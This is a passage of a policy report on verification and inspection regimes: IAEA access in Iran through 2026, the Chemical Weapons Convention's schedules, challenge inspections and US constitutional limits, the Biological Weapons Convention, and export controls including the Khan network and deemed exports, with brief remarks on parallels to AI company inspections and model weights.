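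On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations because Iran had not explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, attacking Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow.

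### The position at the end of 2026

After the strikes, Iran suspended co-operation with the IAEA. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that other governments could then rely only on their own intelligence estimates, so negotiators had no agreed facts to start from. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in principle that inspectors would return, including to the bombed sites. Later that month Britain, France and Germany completed the snapback of UN sanctions, and Iran abandoned the agreement. Inspectors made some visits to undamaged facilities, but on 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began another war and hit nuclear sites again.

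A 14-point memorandum between Washington and Tehran raised hopes in June. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the memorandum left the future of the nuclear programme to later talks. In mid-September Grossi said inspectors had had virtually no access for six months.

The most urgent concern is the highly enriched uranium. The IAEA last estimated the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, and Grossi has warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By December 2026 the IAEA had gone more than 17 months without verifying any of the stock, although it aims to detect a loss within one month.

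The IAEA has never inspected the Isfahan plant. In a confidential November report, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran promised in 2015 to follow a rule requiring states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. It stopped following the rule in 2021, so the IAEA had little time to learn about the plant before the bombing.

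The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It had put this off three times since its finding of non-compliance, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Council met in October, but Russia and China had voted against the referral and could veto any new sanctions. The IAEA reported in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and urged Iran to take small technical steps towards inspection. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station, in the last quarter. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again refused access to the bombed sites, and by early December the two sides had announced no date for inspectors to return.

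### Iran's objections and the Western reply

Iran's first argument is about security. According to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, Iran argues that the United States can obtain what inspectors learn and that nothing guarantees it will not use the information to choose new targets. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Its envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that wartime conditions kept Iran from safely preparing information about the damaged sites.

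Iran also wants something in return for access. It has asked the IAEA's General Conference to consider banning attacks on safeguarded facilities, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*. Eslami says the IAEA cannot demand access until it condemns the strikes. Iran wants to settle inspections as part of a wider deal to end the war. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a "pretext" for the referral.

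The Western governments reply that Iran has a legal duty to allow inspections. Grossi told the Security Council the same thing, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany add that no technical reason prevents the visits, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, argues that no clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suspends inspections until the IAEA issues a political statement. It also claims that openness is the best protection against attack.

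The legal argument is strong because Iran's safeguards agreement applies for as long as it remains a treaty member. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Iran has not done so. The claim about protection is much weaker, because Israel and the United States bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting. There is no public evidence that they used inspectors' data to choose targets, and both countries have their own satellites and spies. Still, a government that expects another attack has good reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is.

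### UNSCOM and the use of inspectors as cover

Iran's fear of spying has a precedent in Iraq. UNSCOM, the UN commission that worked there alongside the IAEA, had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It borrowed most of its experts from governments and relied on American spy planes and other intelligence. When Iraq kept moving documents and equipment to hide them, inspectors secretly listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how. Iraq had not agreed to this, but the purpose was still to find the banned weapons.

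In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agents posing as UNSCOM technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system and intercepted Iraqi military communications for nearly three years without telling the commission. Iraqi complaints about spies, which many diplomats had treated as an excuse for obstruction, were partly true, though Iraq was also obstructing inspections.

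UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let it back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that information should flow only one way. Albright thought inspectors in Iran would need Western intelligence to find hidden sites, so in 2015 he recommended a "two-way street", in which the IAEA would give its results to the governments that had supplied the intelligence. This arrangement might have helped inspectors find more, but it would also have given Iran a better reason to keep them out.

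### Detection, compliance and the use of force

The IAEA was good at detecting breaches where it had access. It measured each increase in Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow noticed that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared, and then found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran said the particles came from an accidental fluctuation in enrichment. The agency was much worse at detecting work away from declared sites. Much of what it learned about Iran's old weapons programme came from foreign intelligence, often more than a decade after the work took place.

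Detecting violations was not enough to make Iran comply. The IAEA Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour, and the United States added much harsher ones. Iran accepted the limits only in 2015, when the other side offered to lift the sanctions. After 2018 the IAEA kept detecting breaches, but Iran no longer received the sanctions relief it had been promised for complying. Inspectors could verify Iran's compliance but had no power to make the United States keep its commitments. The return of UN sanctions in 2025 did not reopen the sites, and Iran cited the sanctions as a reason for refusing access.

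Inspections in Iran had continued despite assassinations of its nuclear scientists and several acts of sabotage, but after the bombing they continued only at Bushehr. Force does not always end inspections. In 1991 a defeated Iraq accepted far more intrusive inspections than before, because the ceasefire required it and the Security Council would keep sanctions in place until it disarmed. The strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 came without such a settlement, and the inspectors lost access. In the years without inspectors in Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies became convinced that it still had chemical and biological weapons, and their governments invaded in 2003 to remove stocks that Iraq had mostly destroyed in 1991.

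## Chemical weapons inspections and the constitutional limits placed on them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) reaches much further into private business than nuclear inspections do, since those mostly involve governments and an industry that governments already control closely. Since 1997, international inspectors have visited ordinary factories that make pesticides, plastics, ink and medicines. Several proposals for inspecting AI companies borrow from the CWC for this reason. The treaty also provoked a long argument in the United States about whether the Constitution lets foreign inspectors onto private property.

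Members promise never to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The treaty has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs the inspectors, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises it. Each member also sets up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and receives the inspectors.

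### Three schedules of chemicals

Under the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks, for example, but becomes a chemical weapon when put in an artillery shell. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors cannot check everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, that determine what companies must declare and which plants inspectors visit.

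Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and VX, along with mustard gas and ricin, which have almost no civilian use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that are a step or two from a weapon and that industry uses in modest amounts. One is thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and can be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use in huge quantities to make plastics. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making nerve agents.

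| Chemicals | A site declares them above | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any production | 24 hours after the first inspection | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes at one plant if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

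### A routine inspection of an ordinary plant

Suppose a factory makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink makers. Every year the company declares how much it made and how much it expects to make. Because the factory makes more than 10 tonnes a year, the OPCW may inspect it up to twice a year. After the first visit, the OPCW and the government normally sign a facility agreement that lists the areas, records and equipment open to inspectors.

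For a later visit, the government gets at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the plant. Company staff first brief the inspectors for up to three hours on safety and how the plant works. The inspectors then follow the chemical from the raw materials to the reactor, the storage tanks and the loading bay. They look for things that a mustard gas producer would need but an ink supplier would not, such as equipment for adding chlorine and unusually elaborate ventilation.

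They also compare the company's records with its tanks, using the same subtraction nuclear inspectors use. If the plant started the year with 5 tonnes, made 50 and shipped 48, it should have 7 left. A missing tonne would be only 2 per cent of the year's output, but a weapons maker could turn it into as much as 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas.

If inspectors want a sample, the plant's staff can take it while the inspectors watch. The inspectors can analyse it on site with a portable instrument, whose software compares the result with a library of weapons-related chemicals and can hide everything else. Like a cloth wipe in a nuclear plant, the test can reveal a banned substance without revealing a manufacturing recipe. Before leaving, the inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the hosts.

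Visits to Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants are much lighter. The OPCW chooses these plants by a weighted lottery, so a visit does not imply that anyone suspects the company.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex protects what inspectors learn. A government may mark the information it hands over as confidential. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, must let only staff who need the information see it, and makes them sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A special commission can hear disputes between a member state and the OPCW about leaks. But under the annex the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and they have legal immunity unless its Director-General waives it. A company that lost a trade secret through an inspector might therefore have nobody to sue.

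### The challenge inspection hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If a member suspects undeclared activity, the treaty lets it demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. The request must name the site and the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion.

The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to do so, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. In the Security Council, by contrast, a single veto was enough to shield North Korea.

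The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable, in hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

| Hour | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the accused state which site the inspectors want to see. |
| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their instructions. |
| 12 | The state starts to record every vehicle leaving the site. |
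| 24 | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, or proposes a wider one. |
| 36 | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they begin to monitor exits and take samples outside it. |
| 108 | The state lets them inside, even if the two sides have spent up to 72 hours arguing over the boundary. |
| 192 | The inspectors finish, having had up to 84 hours inside, unless the state agrees to more. |

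At most declared sites, the state must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

A state can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. It need not record the traffic for the first day, and for up to another day it keeps the record itself. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they may photograph the exits and check departing lorries, but they may not search people or private cars. A state could probably remove documents or a few litres of a chemical in that time. Removing traces of large-scale production would be harder, because inspectors may collect air, soil and wipe samples just outside the boundary as soon as they arrive.

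Inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which the chemical treaty adopted four years before the nuclear protocol did. The host may cover equipment, limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, and let the inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. If they choose five of a site's 20 buildings and only one hides a weapons laboratory, they have a one in four chance of picking it. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that the places they did not see are not being used to violate the treaty.

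The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the inspectors too. They must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. No inspector may come from the accusing or the accused country, although the accusing country may send an observer. A state must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, as long as it does not use them to hide a violation. American lawyers disagreed about how much protection that clause gave.

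### The Fourth Amendment objection

The Fourth Amendment is less strict about regulatory inspections than about police searches for evidence of a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that an occupant can insist on a warrant for a housing inspection, but that a judge may issue one without any evidence against that occupant if the inspections follow reasonable general standards. This is called an administrative warrant, and the Court later applied the same rule to workplaces. In a few closely regulated trades, inspectors need no warrant, as the Court decided in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle scrapyard. The law authorizing those inspections must limit when inspectors come and what they inspect.

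Supporters of the treaty hoped that the chemical industry would count as closely regulated. Roger Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, told a Senate subcommittee before ratification that it would not. He relied on an analysis by law professor John Yoo, who had found that the treaty failed several parts of the *Burger* test. Pilon also thought the exception for closely regulated industries was wrong, since it lets a government escape the warrant requirement by regulating an industry heavily enough.

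Pilon's second objection concerned the inspectors' nationality. He argued that under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only officials who answer to the American people may exercise federal power, so Congress could not give foreign officials the authority to search Americans. Yoo suggested having a federal judge issue a warrant before each search. Pilon replied that this would either reopen the treaty to negotiation or allow every other country to impose the same obstacle. "To the extent we render the Convention constitutional, it ceases to serve its purpose," he said. He also rejected a proposal to stop courts from blocking inspections in advance and to pay damages afterwards for any unconstitutional search, which he compared to restricting somebody's speech and then offering compensation.

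Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, concluded that a judge asked for an ordinary criminal warrant would have to turn down the application or ignore the Fourth Amendment. The judge would have to consider how reliable the accusation was and how the accuser knew, but the accuser would be a foreign government that might have relied on spies and would not want to identify them. The warrant would also have to describe the places and things to be searched, while the treaty requires the accuser to identify only a site. Hersey and Ventura thought an administrative warrant unsuitable as well, because a challenge inspection can reach any business or home, including those with no connection to chemicals.

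They did not think the treaty's clause on constitutional rules would solve the problem. If Iran refused inspectors in order to protect a factory owner's rights, the United States would assume Iran was hiding something. Other countries would draw the same conclusion about an American refusal.

Their argument is persuasive on challenge inspections of private property, though it somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. The treaty requires the accusing country to supply the information behind its suspicion, and the American government could add its own evidence. The argument does not apply to military bases and other government sites, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect. It is also much weaker against routine inspections, because the OPCW chooses those plants by general criteria from a list of declared sites and limits each visit in time and scope, which is close to what the Court asked for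 in *Camara*.

### The Senate's conditions and the 1998 Act

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it for more than four years. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not release it until President Clinton made concessions on reorganising the foreign policy agencies. In September 1996, during the presidential campaign, supporters withdrew it because they feared they would lose. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

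The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) observes that the treaty's supporters and opponents largely agreed on the facts, and neither side believed that inspectors would find every secret weapon. Opponents feared that the treaty would make Americans feel safer than they were. Supporters answered that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder, and that a treaty would give countries grounds for acting against cheats. The large chemical and pharmaceutical trade associations supported the treaty and strongly endorsed its confidentiality rules. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their country to join, because from 2000 members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

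The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One states that nothing in the treaty authorises any action that the Constitution prohibits. Another requires a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection and an administrative warrant for a routine one whenever the owner does not consent. A third bars the OPCW from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. If an OPCW employee leaks an American trade secret and causes a financial loss, the United States must withhold half its yearly contribution unless the Director-General waives the employee's immunity or the injured company is satisfied. The senators recorded concern that the intelligence agencies had a "low level of confidence" in their ability to detect cheating. They told the President to seek a challenge inspection urgently if he had persuasive information about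 a violation that threatened American security.

Congress wrote most of these protections into law in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows that the plant is subject to inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the visit will stay within the limits on the number and length of inspections. The government does not need to suspect the owner of wrongdoing. The warrant must name the areas and documents that inspectors may examine.

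For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause that somebody has broken or is breaking the law. An owner who refuses entry after a judge has authorised the inspection commits an offence.

The Act also bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or sales data other than shipments, unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent must accompany every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, which prevents the government from using a weapons inspection to look for pollution or safety offences. A company that claims an inspector took a trade secret can sue the US government, and if it presents a plausible case, the government must disprove it. This right to sue largely fills the gap that the Confidentiality Annex leaves for American companies.

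The President may also refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The treaty lets a state protect secrets through managed access, but not refuse an inspection altogether. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics warned that the President's power to refuse could put the United States in breach and would encourage other countries to claim the same exemption. They made a similar complaint about the ban on sending samples abroad, which prevents the OPCW from having samples checked by laboratories it chooses and so weakens confidence in the results.

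These criticisms are stronger than those of the American exception from nuclear inspections, because the United States has made the same promise under the chemical treaty as every other member. A President who refused an inspection would be asking the rest of the world to trust him. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so neither the refusal power nor the criminal warrant has been tested in one.

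The American protections caused one early problem, a delay in inspections. Congress passed the Act eighteen months after the treaty took effect, and the government needed another year to write the regulations. Inspectors first visited a commercial chemical plant in the United States in 2000, three years after they began inspecting factories in other countries.

### Bond v. United States

The 1998 Act also makes it a crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, and it adopts the treaty's very broad definition of one. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, found out that her husband had made a close friend of hers pregnant, she put toxic chemicals on the woman's car, letterbox and front door at least 24 times. The woman suffered a slight burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, an offence that can carry a life sentence.

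In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. Six held that the Act did not cover a local assault, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over ordinary policing from the states. The other three thought the Act did cover her conduct and that Congress had no power to pass such a law. The Court did not rule on inspections, but the case shows why definitions matter, because prosecutors used a law implementing a treaty written to restrain governments to charge a woman over an assault motivated by jealousy.

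### What the inspections have found

The regime's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified their destruction until the United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023.

Industry inspections are much less intensive. In a normal year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 19 at Schedule 3 plants and 169 at other organic chemical plants. More than 4,000 plants in the last group are open to inspection, so each can expect a one-day visit about once every 25 years. By comparison, a nuclear location averages about 11 days of inspection a year.

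Inspectors have carried out more than 4,000 industry inspections since 1997, and none has publicly exposed a weapons programme. Either the inspections deter companies and governments from misusing declared plants, or violators work elsewhere. The known violations suggest the second, but they cannot show how many others the inspections prevented.

Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026) repeats Britain's accusation that Russian operatives were responsible, which Russia denies. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had publicly described a secret nerve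 agent programme in 1992, and American officials had long considered Russia's declarations incomplete. The OPCW's members did not add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2019.

No member has ever used a challenge inspection to pursue such suspicions. In 2003 the US government accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of activities inconsistent with the treaty. Its delegation to an OPCW conference that year repeated the charges against Iran and Sudan but did not ask for an inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the delegation said that challenge inspections would not find hidden weapons and could wrongly clear a guilty country. That argument has some merit, because five days pass between notice and access. But the power to demand an inspection cannot deter violations if the accuser expects to learn nothing from it.

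Diplomats and analysts also say that members avoid challenge inspections because an accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources and the accused might demand an inspection in return. Governments have milder options, such as asking for explanations privately or inviting OPCW experts to help with an investigation on their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. Each time members choose one of these, a challenge inspection comes to look like a more hostile act. Challenge inspections might have become more normal if members had used them early and often, including at sites nobody seriously suspected.

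### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country for destruction in 2014, during the civil war. No peacetime inspection had achieved a comparable removal.

But the declaration was false. OPCW experts began to question it in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. Samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and its explanations kept changing. President Bashar al-Assad's government later refused a visa to the experts' leading technical specialist, much as Iran excluded experienced nuclear inspectors. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the members suspended some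 of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, but none of them asked for a challenge inspection.

Access improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors to sites that its predecessor had kept closed. In May 2026, inspectors found chemical munitions that Syria had never declared, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "momentous discovery", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). The Syrian government says the inspectors found more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin.

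Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that in June Syria added a production plant, two storage sites and the hidden munitions to its declaration. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026) notes that the bombs were empty. In September, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, told members in a November 2026 statement that a team had just identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

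The inspectors had correctly suspected for more than a decade that the declaration was incomplete. As in North Korea, they could detect that something was missing but could not go and find it. They got to the weapons after a change of government, not through any power in the treaty.

### The biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

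The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which claimed to make vaccines and other medicines but also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

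From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001, a draft required states to declare their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. Inspectors would have visited randomly selected declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations at a member's request. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes to the text would make it acceptable. The negotiations collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

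American drug companies had opposed routine visits because they feared for their trade secrets. A drug company may spend years developing the strain of microbe that makes its product, and a few cells are enough for a competitor to copy it. A chemical inspector can limit a test to checking whether listed chemicals are present. A biological test that reveals so little is harder to design, because many dangerous microbes occur in nature and in legitimate laboratories. The US government also worried about revealing its research on defences against biological attack. In September 2001 The New York Times disclosed that this secret research included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which inspectors might well have regarded as a violation.

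The US government also argued that inspections would miss violations. Chemical inspectors can look for missing tonnes, but a biological weapons maker can grow a large stock from a tiny sample in days or weeks, in the same tanks that make vaccines, and then sterilise the tanks with steam. This argument is compatible with the government's other objection, that inspections were too intrusive for honest companies, if a drug company's secrets are easier to find than a violation.

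The Soviet case suggests that the claim about missed violations went too far. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites by agreement with Moscow. Their hosts had prepared for the visit and restricted what they could see, but the experts still noticed production capacity far beyond any civilian need and chambers for testing germs in explosions. A laboratory worker also told one of them about smallpox research. They left convinced that the Soviet Union was still working on biological weapons. However, Pasechnik had told them where to look, and an inspector choosing sites at random would not have had that advantage. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but they ended within a few years, and it never opened its main military biological laboratories.

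## Dual-use export controls and the dispute over publishing encryption code

Nuclear and chemical inspectors check what a country does on its own territory. Export controls work at the point of sale, where a government decides what its companies may send abroad and to whom, and the exporters do much of the checking. The rules also cover information, so in the 1990s American judges had to decide whether the government could require a licence to publish computer code. People now ask the same question about model weights.

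### How a licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Separate laws cover weapons and nuclear materials. Suppose a company in Ohio makes precise pressure gauges, which chip factories use and uranium enrichment plants need. Before selling one abroad, it must answer four questions:

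1. What is the item? The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a code. The gauge's code is 2B230, in which the first 2 means materials processing, B means production and test equipment, and the second 2 means that the government controls it to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Companies usually work out the code themselves, but they can ask BIS.
2. Where is it going? A chart shows which countries require a licence for each reason for control.
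3. Who will receive it? BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. They need a licence for some or all American goods, including many that other buyers get freely, and BIS often refuses.
4. What will the buyer do with it? If the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that an item is for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, it needs a licence even if the item is on no list.

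If the company needs a licence, officials from Commerce and other departments review the application. In the early 2020s BIS received roughly 40,000 applications a year and approved most of them. Exporters must keep their records for five years, and a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison. BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who turns down installation and training or whose address belongs to a freight company.

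American officers visit some foreign buyers to check that the goods are where they should be, but the officers need the host government's consent. Since 2022, BIS has been able to restrict trade with a buyer if its government blocks a visit for 60 days, and to move the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days. BIS can cut off supply itself, whereas the IAEA must persuade a divided Security Council to punish a refusal.

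Export controls depend heavily on what buyers say about themselves. In 2012 American prosecutors charged a sales manager at the Shanghai office of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, over the export of thousands of pressure gauges. He and his colleagues had obtained licences in the names of legitimate Chinese businesses and passed the gauges to other customers. He later pleaded guilty.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims licensing authority over certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a factory built with it. In 2020 it used the rule to stop Taiwanese factories from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The rule requires no inspectors abroad, but it works only while foreign factories need American technology.

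### The Wassenaar Arrangement

A country achieves little by refusing to export something if another country sells it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, is meant to prevent this for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. Members agree on common lists of goods to control, and each writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

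Members also tell one another about licences they have refused. For the most sensitive dual-use items, a member may approve a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, but it must notify the others within 60 days. Wassenaar's predecessor, a Cold War committee of the United States and its allies, was stricter, because any member could block another's sensitive exports to communist countries.

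Changes to the lists require every member's agreement, so any member can block them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began blocking updates, the United States and several allies started to adopt matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. This kept the controls current but gave up on a single list that rivals share.

### The Khan network

The most damaging known failure of export controls began when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went home from the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. He had worked there in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

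Governments would have blocked an order for complete centrifuges, so Pakistan ordered the parts separately from ordinary engineering firms. A Dutch company supplied about 6,500 tubes of specially hardened steel, and Swiss companies sold valves and equipment for handling uranium gas. A British company sold inverters, which control the speed of the centrifuge motors, supposedly for a textile mill. Several of these sales were legal because the control lists of the time covered finished nuclear equipment much better than its components.

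From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates used the same methods to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 machines. Khan's partner in Dubai, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, had a Malaysian engineering company make thousands of the parts. The company said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian law did not require a licence, and the parts went through Dubai's free-trade zone, where few officials asked where goods were going.

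American and British intelligence agencies had been following the network for years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December, and what it handed over confirmed Khan's role. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

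Each supplier had seen one order that made sense by itself, and no licensing office had seen all the orders. Better paperwork in Europe would not have stopped parts made in Malaysia. Spies found what the routine system had missed, as they had in Iraq.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups and to set controls on end-users and on the export, transit and re-export of related materials. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it has no inspectors and sets no penalty for doing nothing. Malaysia did not pass its export control law until 2010.

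### Deemed exports and published research

Khan took his designs home in his luggage and his memory. American rules try to prevent this by also controlling "technology", the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. If an engineer in California shows an Indian colleague the drawings for a controlled machine, the law treats it as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which bases the destination on the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign.

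A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a foreign scientist can join a project. Employers who sponsor foreign workers for several common visas must state on the application whether the job requires such a licence. Some laboratories lock rooms and computers or keep people off projects because of their nationality. Most of the export control system monitors companies, but this part treats individuals differently by nationality, regardless of their conduct.

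In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee physicist, to four years in prison, in part for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. He broke the separate rules for military technology, which apply the same principle.

Most university science avoids these controls because published information is exempt. Research that scientists intend to publish also needs no licence, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, although encryption code is an exception. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that they lose this exclusion for fundamental research if they let a sponsor restrict publication or accept limits on team members' nationality. The exclusion covers the results, but equipment and secret information used in the research generally remain controlled, according to Stony Brook University's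 *Fundamental Research*.

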